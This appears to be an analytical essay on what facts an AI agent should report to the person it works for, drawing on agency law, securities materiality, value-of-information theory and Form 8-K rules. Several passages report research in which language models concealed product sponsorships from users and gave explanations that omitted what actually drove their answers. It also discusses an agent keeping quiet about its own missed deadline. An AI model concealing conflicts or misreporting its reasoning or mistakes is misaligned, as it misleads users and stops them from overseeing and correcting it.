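In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo! Inc.* (2016), a Delaware court considered how Yahoo's chief executive had hired her second-in-command. The court held that she might have breached her duty by failing to comply with the board's directives about the hiring. It held that she might also have breached her duty to inform the board, which was her principal for this purpose, by withholding material information about changes to the new executive's pay. DeMott takes the case to show that the facts an agent must provide include facts about the agent's own actions or inaction.

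The Delaware Supreme Court dealt with a closer question about fiduciary duty in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020). John Haley, the chairman and chief executive of Towers Watson, led its merger negotiations with Willis. The shareholders who sued alleged that a large Willis shareholder sent him a proposal that could have raised his pay fivefold after the merger, and that he did not tell the Towers Watson board. The court reversed the dismissal of the claim, according to a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson.

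*Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (2020), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that the directors knew the CEO was in line to run the merged company, which would be twice the size, and that he would probably earn much more. According to Sherry's *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged* (2020), one justice dissented because he thought the details of the proposal added nothing material to what the board already knew. The majority thought the conflict would have been material to the board. The justices disagreed about the total mix of information, but here the recipients were a handful of directors whose actual knowledge the court could examine.

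Neither decision was a final finding that the executive had breached a duty, so they are better as illustrations than as precedents for an AI agent. In both, and in the case of the horse, the missing facts concerned the agent's own conduct or interests. California Civil Code section 2020 requires an agent to use ordinary diligence to keep the principal informed of what the agent does in the course of the agency. Under that rule, the AI agent would have to tell the owner about the missed cancellation, whether or not $900 is a lot of money to her.

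### How the duty differs from securities materiality

The two standards differ on five points.

| | Reasonable-investor test | Section 8.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgment counts | An imagined investor of ordinary good sense | This principal, as far as the agent knows or has reason to know her wishes |
| Standing duty to speak | None in the test itself, so another rule has to supply it | Yes |
| Threshold | A substantial likelihood that the investor would think the fact important | The principal would wish to have the fact, or it is material to the agent's duties |
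| Timing | When the company makes a statement, files a document or asks for a vote | Throughout the relationship, as facts arise |
| Change by agreement | A single investor cannot change what the company must disclose | The principal can decline kinds of information |

An agent has reason to know a wish that its principal has expressed or that follows from how she has behaved, but not a dislike she has kept to herself. This helps decide how much of the real principal to include in the "position" of a reasonable person, because only what she has shown the agent counts.

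An agent that doesn't yet know its principal has to guess from what a reasonable person would want to know, so the two standards give nearly the same answers at first. The answers differ more as the agent gets to know its principal.

The threshold in section 8.11 looks lower than the reasonable-investor standard, since people wish to know many things that they wouldn't call important. An owner who enjoys catching suppliers out might want to hear about the $60 overcharge. But the threshold can also be higher, because a busy owner may not wish to hear about a price rise that most owners would find important. It depends on how much detail the principal wants. The section gives the agent no figure or probability to apply, and the limit of "reasonable effort" concerns how hard the agent must try, not how much the principal should have to read.

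Agency law does use a test closer to securities materiality when an agent asks the principal to consent to a conflict of interest. Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), the consent is valid only if the agent has disclosed the material facts that "would reasonably affect the principal's judgment". The agent may leave out facts that the principal has indicated she already knows or doesn't wish to know. If the software agent's developer earned a commission from one of the suppliers, this would be the relevant test for asking the owner to accept the arrangement.

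Timing is looser than in securities law, where a filing or a vote fixes when the reader needs the information. Section 8.11 sets no deadline, though a reasonable effort presumably includes telling the principal while she can still use the fact. The duty can begin before the principal hires the agent. In *Martin v. Heinold Commodities*, an Illinois case that DeMott describes, a commodities broker had to explain its fees to *prospective* clients because the fees were complicated and clients could not easily find out about them elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the developer of an AI agent should explain how it makes money from the agent before the customer hands over a budget.

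The principal's power to decline information is useful but limited. DeMott points out that company directors' own duties restrict how far they can shield themselves from what senior officers know. An agent should also be slow to infer that its principal would rather not hear something, because, as DeMott observes, it may withhold a fact after misunderstanding her wishes. This mistake is much more likely when the agent guesses that she hates bad news than when she has told it "don't tell me about increases below $2,000."

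### The data move and the disliked supplier

If the owner has never mentioned where her data are stored, both standards require the agent to report that a supplier is moving the data abroad. Under section 8.11, it is enough that the move bears on whether the agent should renew the contract.

Suppose she told the agent in its first week that she didn't want to hear about hosting. Under the reasonable-investor test, a sensible owner with client files would still consider the move important, so the agent should report it. Under section 8.11, the agent may stay silent because she has declined this kind of information. Silence respects her choice, but it may be a mistake, because she was probably thinking about server outages, not about a promise to a client that its records would stay in the country. The agent should interpret her instruction in light of her interests, as agency law generally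 expects agents to do. If it knows about the promise, it should mention the move and ask whether she meant to exclude such cases.

The reasonable-investor test gives the agent no reason to mention the renewal with the disliked supplier, but the owner's remark gives it reason to know that she would wish to hear about it. The agent should tell her before it signs, while she can still stop the renewal. The weight the remark deserves depends on how she made it. "I never want to deal with them again" is close to an instruction, so the agent should wait for her decision. A grumble about a late delivery two years ago may justify no more than a line in the monthly summary.

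An AI agent that can search every email its principal has written will find many passing complaints. If it treats each one as a standing wish, it will send her reports about matters she has forgotten she cared about. A human bookkeeper forgets most such remarks, but section 8.11 does not specify which ones an AI agent should disregard.

### Whether an AI agent can meet the duty

Cheong and colleagues accept that the duty to inform is sound for human agents but argue that AI agents cannot reliably fulfil it. They cite the unreliable memory described in the first section, along with evidence about confidence and reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice questions, but the match breaks down on open-ended questions and gets worse when models put their confidence into words. Turpin and colleagues showed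 in 2023 that irrelevant features, such as the position of the right option in sample questions, could sway a model's answer, and that the model then wrote a plausible explanation that didn't mention them. An agent that explains why it renewed a contract may therefore give reasons that had little influence on its decision.

AI agents also have trouble estimating what their work will cost, whereas a lawyer can usually estimate her hours before starting. Bai and colleagues, whom Cheong and colleagues cite, found in 2026 that the computing an agent used on the same coding task could vary thirtyfold between runs of the same model. Leading models also systematically underestimated their own use when asked to predict it. An agent therefore cannot reliably tell its principal beforehand how much of her money it will spend on such a task.

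Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product around it and the user all influence what it does, so it can be unclear whom the agent serves. Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models and found that most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and that models also concealed the sponsorship from users. An agent subject to these competing influences may know what its principal would wish to know and still leave it out.

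Finally, Cheong and colleagues argue that nothing makes an AI agent comply. A human agent who hides a mistake risks her income and reputation and may have to pay damages, but an AI agent faces none of these risks. Holding someone else liable is also difficult, because so many companies contribute to the agent's behaviour that an injured user may be unable to show which one caused the failure. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, but courts identify that scope partly by asking about personal motives and human failings such as drunkenness, which are of little use in judging software. Kolt (2026) similarly doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

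These objections don't all apply to the same facts. Poor access to its own reasoning makes an agent's account of why it did something unreliable, but it matters much less for whether the cancellation date passed. An agent can report the missed date from the contract and the invoice, and a second program can check the report. Section 8.11 requires a reasonable effort rather than perfect self-knowledge, and human agents are often wrong about their own motives as well.

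Cost is a real problem, but an agent that cannot forecast its spending can still say so, report what it has spent so far and stop at a limit. Having several masters is a more serious problem, mainly when one of the others gains from the agent's silence. A developer with no connection to the supplier has no motive to hide the data move, but if the developer earns a commission on renewals, the owner has good reason to distrust the agent's silence about a cheaper product.

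The lack of deterrence affects how people enforce a standard, not what it should contain. Cheong and colleagues say that a fiduciary duty becomes a "design specification" when the agent is software, because its makers have to build in the caution that a human agent would exercise for her own reasons. They present this as a defect, but developers need a specification, and "tell the user what you have reason to think she would wish to know" could be one. The remaining objection is empirical, that today's systems may follow it badly. That can change, and Cheong and colleagues accept that the failures they document may look different within a year.

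Developers already write such specifications. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a passage on being forthright (volunteering information), and OpenAI's Model Spec covers telling the user about an action's side effects. These documents are a developer's instructions to its model, and they don't by themselves give the user a legal claim when the model fails to follow them.

### Putting the duty on developers and deployers

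*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes a duty of loyalty for developers, which train the models, and deployers, which offer agents to users. It rejects a duty on the software itself, because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay a judgment. It also doesn't expect judges to create the duty, because a user doesn't control a developer the way a principal controls an agent. The brief therefore uses agency law as a template and recommends that Congress legislate, starting with sectors such as health care and finance.

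The proposal has four parts:

- Companies would disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence an agent's decisions.
- They would not let agents steer users toward their own products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They would use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
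- They would obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

This deals directly with the problem of several masters, but its duty to disclose is much narrower than the one in section 8.11, because it covers the company's conflicts of interest and not the facts an agent comes across in its work. The owner would learn about a developer's commission but not necessarily about the data move. Genasci Smith and colleagues are also sceptical of disclosure as a remedy, because it helps only users who have an alternative and the time and skill to evaluate what they are told. They doubt that private lawsuits would be enough either, since users won't see most breaches and each one will do them little harm.

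Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* has a broader list of duties. Warner published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21. It would give consumers a right to use AI agents on large online platforms. Warner (2026) says that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". Under the draft, an agent must not act against the user's "directions or reasonable expectations" and must show the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Its provider must take reasonable measures to ensure it complies. Neither a contract nor the user's consent can waive these duties.

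The draft requires an agent to keep real-time records of its actions and to show them to the user *on request*, but it does not expressly require the agent to volunteer anything. A right to records on request is nearly useless for the missed cancellation, because the owner has no reason to ask about something she doesn't know happened. A court might read a duty to inform into the prudent person's care or the user's reasonable expectations, but Congress could settle this by adding one sentence to the bill.

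The bill's reach is also limited. It applies to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month, which excludes most suppliers of business software. It attributes violations to the provider when there is a "pattern or practice" of them, so a single missed date might have no consequences. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user and who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

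Placing the duty on companies answers the objection about deterrence, since companies have money and reputations to lose, but the agent still needs a standard. A developer with a million customers cannot know that one of them dislikes a particular supplier, so it can comply only by building an agent that notices such things and reports them. Until a statute requires more, a firm can put the duty in its contract. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to require terms on logging, incident notification and liability from the vendors of their agents. The owner of the software budget could define an "incident" to include any mistake by the agent that costs her money.

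## Value of information as the test

A principal may wish to know far more than she has time to read, and section 8.11 contains no rule for weighing that wish against her time. Under decision theory's rule, the agent should tell her a fact when the expected gain from the decision she would then make is worth more than the attention the fact requires. The calculation goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966).

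### The formula

Suppose a person has to choose an action *a* without knowing some fact *θ* about the world. She gives each possible *θ* a probability *b(θ)*, and *U(θ, a)* measures how well the action turns out if *θ* is true. If she acts now, the best result she can expect is

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a).

She could also ask a question first, at a cost *c*. Each possible answer *y* has a probability *p(y)* and would change her beliefs from *b* to *b_y*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define the net value of the question as

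Net value = Σ_y p(y) V(b_y) − V(b) − c.

The sum is the result she can expect if she hears the answer before choosing. She should ask the question if its net value is above zero. Leaving cost aside, a question can't have negative value, because she can always ignore the answer. Its value is zero if every possible answer would leave her doing the same thing. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, a tutorial for health modellers, likewise says that information has value only if it changes the decision. It also explains that the expected value of perfect information, which is the value of learning everything, is an upper limit on the value of learning anything less.

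### Finding out and passing on

The value-of-information formula applies to a question whose answer is still unknown, but an agent deciding whether to report already knows the answer and is mainly uncertain about what its principal would do with it.

In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995), Horvitz and Barry worked out the value of passing on known information for NASA. Engineers at Mission Control in Houston monitored the Space Shuttle's engines on crowded screens. If something went wrong during an engine burn, they had to decide quickly whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel, and a mistake could destroy the Shuttle. The computer already had every sensor reading, so the only drawback of showing one more was the time the engineer would spend on it. Horvitz and Barry calculated what an engineer would do with and without the extra reading, then judged both actions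 by everything the computer knew.

In a simplified form, the value of an agent's report is

Value of report = Σ_θ p(θ) [U(θ, a₁) − U(θ, a₀)] − c.

Here *p(θ)* is the probability of each possibility given all the agent's information, *a₀* is what the principal would do without the report, *a₁* is what she would do with it, and *c* is what she loses by spending attention on it. If the agent isn't sure what she would do, it averages over her possible actions. Horvitz and Barry counted this loss as delay, because an engineer who reads for longer acts later. They tested the method in a prototype that used colour to highlight critical readings.

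### The possible withdrawal

In the subscriptions case, the agent has found a 5% chance of a product withdrawal that would cost the firm $150,000. Suppose that without the agent's report, the owner would put the chance at 1%. She would then expect to lose $1,500 by staying with the product, and the report would raise that to $7,500. Whether it changes her decision depends on the cost of switching to another product.

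| Cost of switching | Without the report | With the report | Gain from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | She stays | She stays | $0 |
| $2,000 | She stays | She switches | $5,500 |

If switching is certain to cost $10,000, the report is worth nothing. But the owner may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a friend's company would move the data cheaply. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that switching would cost her only $2,000, the report is worth 0.3 × ($7,500 − $2,000) = $1,650, before subtracting the cost of interrupting her.

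The search for this fact was worth less than the fact itself. Suppose the agent had started with the owner's 1% estimate because it saw a one-in-five chance that a search would reveal a 5% risk and a four-in-five chance that it would reveal none. Only finding the 5% risk would lead the owner to switch, so the search was worth 0.2 × $1,650 = $330. An agent that had found the risk and used the $330 figure to decide whether to report it would undervalue the news by a factor of five.

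Further inquiry can be valuable even when the report itself is not. If switching is certain to cost $10,000, the owner would still benefit from knowing for sure whether the maker will withdraw the product. She would then switch only in the 5% of cases where the product is withdrawn, which would reduce her expected cost from $7,500 to $500. Perfect information is therefore worth $7,000, and the agent might do well to question the maker before concluding that it has nothing to report.

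A report that contains only part of what the agent knows can have negative value, unlike the answer to a question. Suppose the agent warns the owner of the 5% risk but omits that the maker has promised to cover $120,000 of any customer's losses. Securities lawyers would call this warning a half-truth. The true expected loss from staying is 5% of the remaining $30,000, or $1,500. If the owner can switch for $2,000, the warning will lead her to switch, and she will be $500 worse off than if the agent had said nothing.

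### The cost of interrupting

How much a report disrupts the principal also depends on what she is doing when it arrives. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, describes a system that decides when to alert computer users to new email. The system used evidence such as a user's calendar, the sound in her office and her use of the mouse and keyboard to estimate what she was concentrating on. It then calculated the expected disruption from an alert by averaging the disruption to each possible activity, weighted by the probability that she was engaged in it.

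The system would alert the user only if the loss she would avoid by learning the news now, instead of when she next checked her messages, exceeded the cost of the alert. In the software agent's case, telling the owner is worth $1,650 compared with never telling her. If she will read a monthly summary next week and can switch just as cheaply then, an immediate message adds nothing. If the contract renews tomorrow, the full $1,650 depends on reaching her today. Horvitz and colleagues also noted that one alert can cover several messages, which raises its value without adding interruptions.

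Suppose the owner spends ten minutes reading and considering the warning, and her time is worth $150 an hour. The interruption then costs $25, far less than $1,650. But $25 is a low threshold. The agent should report the $1,600 price rise if there is even a 2% chance that she could talk the supplier out of it, because the expected gain is $32. If the agent considered each matter separately, dozens a month could pass this test. The cost of each report therefore has to include its effect on how carefully she reads the next, which has to be estimated from the evidence about fatigue.

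### How the rule differs from the legal tests

Under *TSC*, a fact can be material even if it would not have changed the shareholder's vote. Suppose an owner would lose $10,000 for certain by switching, while staying carries a 5% chance of losing $150,000. She would want to consider that risk before deciding, so it is probably material. Under the value-of-information rule, a warning about it has no value if she would stay either way. The two tests give more similar results when the agent is less certain about its principal, because a fact she would take seriously usually has some chance of changing her mind.

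The probability-magnitude test from *Basic v. Levinson* measures the size of a risk whether or not anyone can act on it. The possible withdrawal of a product is just as large a risk when no other product can do the job and no precaution would help, but reporting it then has no value for the owner's decision. Conversely, a free settings change that would save the firm $300 a year is insignificant beside a $400,000 budget, but it is worth reporting if only the owner can make it and it takes her a minute.

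The value-of-information rule weighs the benefit of each report against the attention it takes, so the threshold for reporting is higher when the principal is busier. Neither legal test explicitly weighs attention. The *TSC* Court dealt with trivia by setting a higher threshold for everyone.

The rule reproduces the law's "total mix". If the owner already believes the chance of withdrawal is 5%, the report is worth nothing because she will act on that belief anyway.

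### Language-model agents that calculate whether to ask

Researchers have used value of information to decide when language-model agents should ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites several examples, including 2025 work by Kobalczyk and colleagues that treats a clarifying question as a kind of experiment.

Dong and colleagues had a language model estimate the probabilities in their formula. The model listed what the user might want, predicted how the user would answer each candidate question, and asked the best one if its net value was positive. They tested this method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online from a vague request. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence was high enough.

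The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of animal guessing, worth 1 point per correct answer, and diagnosis, worth 10. Dong and colleagues tried nine settings and picked the best alternative separately at each cost, so even a tie is a good result for a method that needs no tuning.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
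| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The method did worse at the two highest costs. At a cost of 0.20, the agent would have done better to ask no questions, but it overestimated how much they would help.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that compares the value of asking with the value of acting immediately. In one test, an agent did household tasks, such as making an omelette, for a user with hidden preferences. When given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

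REVOIR also took account of whether mistakes were easy to fix. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, it asked fewer questions, and it needed less clarification overall than the other methods. Likewise, a warning is worth less if the principal can easily undo the result later.

Many systems make the mistake of asking whatever question would most reduce their uncertainty, even if the answer wouldn't improve the result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested two such methods on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, both came close to REVOIR in correctness when the first answer was final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

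This distinction helps explain a less favourable result in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. It rated each question's demand on the user's attention from one to three units, with higher ratings for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. Limiting the agent to three questions cut the total demand on attention by 36% and lowered the task score by 2.8 points out of 100. A filter adapted from Dong and colleagues' method lowered the score by 2 points and didn't reduce the demand on attention. Three GPT models scored 4.6 points lower with both the filter and the three-question limit than with the limit alone, for the same demand on attention.

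The filter, however, approved a question if the answer would make the agent sufficiently more certain of what the user meant. It did not estimate how much the answer would improve the task score. Among approved questions, its estimates did not correlate with a separate judge's ratings of their usefulness. The experiment is therefore evidence against using uncertainty as a substitute for value, but it does not show how well the original method would have done. It also shows that a simple cap can outperform a calculation based on poor estimates.

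Zhang and colleagues also calculated how highly a user must value her attention for a cap on questions to be worthwhile. Questions beyond the first three earned about 1.8 points per unit of attention, so the cap benefits only a user who would give up more than that to save a unit.

*PRISM* (2026) is closer to reporting than these experiments on asking, because it concerns agents that offer help without a request. Its method weighs the harm of a false alarm, meaning an unwanted interruption, against the harm of staying silent when the user needed help. If silence is four times as harmful as a false alarm, a decision theorist would interrupt whenever the chance that the user needs help is above 20%. If silence is only twice as harmful, the threshold is 33%. In the basic version of the system, lowering the ratio from four to two reduced false alarms from 33% of all interventions to 29%, and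 the agent still caught every case where help was needed.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review, found that the field's evidence came mainly from constructed examples, replays of old data and short simulations. In a simulation, the experimenter writes down the user's preferences in advance, and the simulated user never gets tired of answering questions.

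### What the agent has to know about its principal

To calculate the value of a report, the agent has to know what its principal could do, what she would choose and how much she would gain. Horvitz and Barry had expert trainers build models of what less experienced engineers believed about the Shuttle's engines. The trainers usually started with an expert's model and removed the details a trainee wouldn't know. Even with this help, Horvitz and Barry were concerned about the effort. A software agent has no trainer who can describe the owner of a 40-person firm.

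Rough estimates are often good enough. With an interruption cost of $25, the agent should report the possible withdrawal if there is more than about a 0.5% chance that the owner can switch for $2,000, so it doesn't matter much whether the true figure is 10% or 30%. Horvitz and Barry also suggested a simpler rule of showing information whenever it could change the best action.

The value-of-information test is harder to apply when the agent can't put a price on the outcome. If a supplier moves client records abroad, the agent would have to estimate the cost of breaking a promise to a client, including the embarrassment. Under the reasonable-investor test, it only has to decide whether a sensible owner would consider the move important, which is easier and probably less prone to false precision.

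People also want information for reasons other than an immediate decision. Knowing about the missed cancellation could lead the owner to check the agent's work more closely. If there is a 10% chance she would add a check that saves $2,000, the report is worth $200. An agent that considers only the current contract will miss this value. REVOIR has a similar limitation because it evaluates only one step ahead. A fact the owner can't use today may become valuable next month if the same supplier raises its price again.

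An owner may want information that doesn't affect any decision. She may want to be able to answer a client's questions, or feel that she should know what happens in her own firm. *Proactive Service Agents* allows for such benefits by separating the pure information value of a question from its total value, which can include the immediate effects of the interaction. The agent could likewise add the owner's satisfaction at being informed to the value of a report. But it would then be estimating how much she wishes to know something, which is close to what section 8.11 already requires, and the formula would add only a deduction for the attention the report takes.

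The most serious problem is an agent that is too sure of its own model. If it is certain that switching costs $10,000, it will calculate that the warning is worthless and say nothing. The owner knows a cheaper way to switch but has no reason to mention it. The agent never learns that it was wrong, so it will make the same mistake again.

Current models have trouble judging how much they know. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases. More reasoning doesn't necessarily make an agent more willing to ask questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini decide whether to ask, it asked very few questions at reasoning effort settings above low, and its answers did not consistently improve.

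A developer could require the agent to assume at least a 1% chance that the principal has a good option the agent doesn't know about. In the subscriptions case, this would make the warning worth $55, still more than the $25 cost of the interruption. But the agent would have to guess how good the unknown option might be, and an overconfident agent may guess badly. A safer rule would require the agent to report any sufficiently large risk, even when it can't think of anything the principal could do about it. This would bring back the probability-magnitude test as a minimum.

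## Fixed lists of reportable events, as in Form 8-K

A rule that makes an agent report every large risk is a list with one entry. American public companies have a much longer list. Between their regular reports, they must file a Form 8-K whenever one of the events named on the form occurs. They have four business days to file for most events, according to the SEC's investor guide *How to Read an 8-K*. A rule that names the event or fact a company must disclose is called a line-item requirement.

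### What the form lists

Some items on Form 8-K require a company to report an event whether or not it is important. A company must report a change of auditor under Item 4.01, and the departure of a director, the chief executive or certain other officers under Item 5.02. Item 5.02 applies both to a chief financial officer who resigns in a dispute over the accounts and to a director who retires at 75, as expected.

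Other entries contain the word "material". Item 1.01 covers a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business, and Item 1.05 covers a material cybersecurity incident. For these entries, the form adds a duty to disclose and a deadline, but the company still has to apply the *TSC* test to decide whether the agreement or incident is material.

Item 8.01, "Other Events", is voluntary. A company may use it to report anything not listed elsewhere that it thinks shareholders would find important.

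Companies must report a change of auditor on Form 8-K, even though many change auditors simply to get better service. The Council of Institutional Investors' *SEC Solicitation of Public Comment on Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter on behalf of pension funds and other large shareholders, cites figures from the audit regulator that help explain why. Between 2005 and 2024, about 3% of companies a year had to correct and reissue their accounts because of a serious error. Just under 30% of these corrections followed a change of auditor in the previous year, while only 11% of all companies change auditors in a typical year.

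Together these figures imply that roughly 8% of companies that changed auditors had to reissue their accounts within about a year, compared with 2.4% of the others. Because more than nine in ten changes were not followed by a reissue, a company that had to decide whether its own change was important could nearly always say no in good faith, and investors would lose a useful warning sign. The same letter also contains a request that companies explain every change in plain English. Current rules require reasons only after a disagreement with the auditor or in a few other circumstances.

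### The 2004 expansion

The list grew considerably after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. On March 11, 2004, the SEC voted to add events such as entering or ending a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business and taking on a material debt, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Votes to Adopt Additional 8-K Requirements* (2004). Cooley's *SEC Posts Form 8-K Final Rules* (2004) explains that the SEC first proposed a deadline of two business days but settled on four after commenters objected that two was too short and that the proposal required too much analysis.

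The SEC also dropped a proposed entry for losing a material customer. A company can therefore lose its largest customer without having to file, unless a material agreement of the listed kind ends at the same time. Item 1.01 leaves a similar gap. It applies only once there is a binding agreement, so the merger talks in *Basic* would not have triggered it, however likely they were to succeed.

Managers who have four days to judge whether something is material will sometimes get it wrong, so the SEC created a limited safe harbour. Under it, a company's failure to file on time for certain items does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5. Mondaq's *Accelerated and Expanded Form 8-K Disclosure* says the protection lasts only until the company's next periodic report is due and doesn't cover false statements in a Form 8-K. The SEC's 2004 release applied the safe harbour to seven items: material agreements,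 their termination, new debts, events that make debts fall due early, the costs of closing operations, write-downs of assets, and a company's own conclusion that investors should no longer rely on its past accounts. It did not cover changes of auditor or departures of officers.

The SEC was thus lenient where managers had to make a difficult judgment and strict where they only had to notice that something had happened. An owner might likewise forgive her software agent for misjudging whether a rumour about a supplier was serious, but not for failing to mention a cancellation date it knew it had missed.

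Research suggests that investors do care about the listed events. *The New Form 8-K Disclosures* (Lerman and Livnat, 2010) found unusual trading volume and price swings around filings under both the old and the new items, though this average result doesn't show that every filing mattered. *The 8-K Trading Gap* (Cohen, Jackson and Mitts, 2015) found that company insiders earned abnormal profits on trades they made after an event but before the filing. Even a four-day delay can be valuable to someone who already knows the news. Companies need that time to consult lawyers and draft the filing, but an AI agent can write its report within minutes of reading a notice.

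### Item 1.05 and the start of the clock

Item 1.05, which the SEC added in 2023, requires a company to describe a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of *determining that it is material*, which may be long after discovering it. If the deadline ran from discovery, a company would have to report before it knew what the intruders had taken. But this also lets the company influence when its deadline begins, so the rule requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay". The SEC extended the limited safe harbour to this item.

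Several companies soon filed under Item 1.05 without having determined that the incident they reported was material. In January 2024 Microsoft reported that hackers linked to a foreign state had read its senior managers' emails. It said the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer. UnitedHealth made a similar statement in February about an attack on Change Healthcare, its medical-claims subsidiary. That attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion in 2024.

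In May 2024 Erik Gerding, the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, asked companies to use an item other than Item 1.05, such as Item 8.01, to report cybersecurity incidents that were immaterial or that they had not yet assessed for materiality. He was concerned that including these incidents under Item 1.05, which is headed "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", would confuse investors. He didn't want to discourage voluntary reports. A company that later found an incident material would still have to file under Item 1.05.

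UnitedHealth's case shows why early reports are useful, because the attack it reported as "not yet determined" turned out to be very expensive. Gerding's request preserves both these reports and the meaning of the heading. An AI agent could also use two headings, one for matters it has judged important and another for matters it is still looking into. Its reporting deadline should run from when it receives a notice, because if the deadline ran from when it reached a conclusion, the agent could postpone the report by continuing to think.

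In SIFMA's joint letter *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five banking and securities associations ask the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, on cybersecurity incidents, and rely on Item 8.01, periodic reports and the general duty to disclose material information. They also complain that the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident is unclear because it includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", which could mean repeated attacks by one hacker, similar attacks by different hackers, or attacks with something in common over a long period. The Council of Institutional Investors wants to keep the cybersecurity rules, because companies have had little experience with them and the disclosures will probably change as AI develops.

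### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call a requirement to report every change of auditor a *rule* and a requirement to report whatever is material a *standard*. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the two by when someone has to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers do most of this work when they write a rule, whereas the people subject to a standard do it each time they act, and a court may do it again afterwards. A rule is therefore more attractive when the same situation comes up often, because the effort of writing it is spread over many uses.

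Fixed lists suit common events in an agent's work, such as price rises and missed dates. One developer can write a list for a million customers. A principal who reads the list knows what to expect, and if a listed event doesn't appear in the monthly report, she can reasonably assume that the agent didn't come across it. A second program can compare the supplier notices in the inbox with the agent's reports and flag any notices the agent failed to report. It would be much harder for that program to check whether the agent had correctly judged what a sensible owner would find important.

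A list also makes it harder for an agent to excuse not reporting something. An agent that has missed a cancellation date can think of several reasons, some of them quite good, why $900 doesn't matter in a budget of $400,000. Those reasons are irrelevant if the list requires it to report any deadline it misses.

Language models weaken one part of Kaplow's argument, that standards are expensive to apply. A company may have to pay lawyers to discuss whether a single event meets a standard, while a model can consider dozens of matters in a few minutes at little cost. But someone still has to spend time checking whether the agent applied the standard properly.

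The best argument for a standard is that nobody can foresee everything. The Supreme Court made a related point in *Basic* when it said that any rule based on a single fact must include too much or too little. The Council of Institutional Investors, which favours combining rules and standards, accepts that rules go out of date more quickly, especially in fields such as technology. A 2015 list of software risks would probably not have included a supplier's use of its customers' files to train an AI model.

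People can also structure their actions to avoid the events on a list. If a supplier learns that its customers' agents report price rises but not changes to the product, it can keep the price the same and move a popular feature into a more expensive plan. Under a materiality standard, the agents would have to report this change, because a sensible owner would see it as effectively a price rise.

Lists can produce uninformative reports as well. Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks. According to the banking associations, these descriptions are now very similar, partly because companies copy one another. The associations have an interest in fewer requirements, but the complaint is plausible. An agent told to report on supplier risk every month would probably also write much the same paragraph each time.

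Lists still need interpretation, though usually less than a standard does. In questions and answers on Form 8-K, the SEC (2017) considered whether a company about to publish a periodic report can disclose an event there instead of in a separate filing. The deadline also has exceptions. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) notes that for shareholders' nominations of directors, the four days run from when the company determines the expected date of its meeting.

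### The 2026 review and the materiality overlay

The SEC is reconsidering how much to rely on lists. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of all of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main collection of rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) argues that the regulation produces a great deal of immaterial information along with the material, and invites the public to suggest changes.

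Several law firms proposed a "materiality overlay", a general clause that would let a company omit immaterial information even if a line item requires it. In July, Atkins (2026) said in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* that the idea "may be helpful", because the SEC cannot ensure that every line item will be material for every company. He added that an overlay would shorten filings only if companies used it. Some companies keep old disclosures, or add new ones because a competitor has, without asking whether they are material. Permission to omit immaterial information has little effect on a writer who worries more about leaving something out than about including too much.

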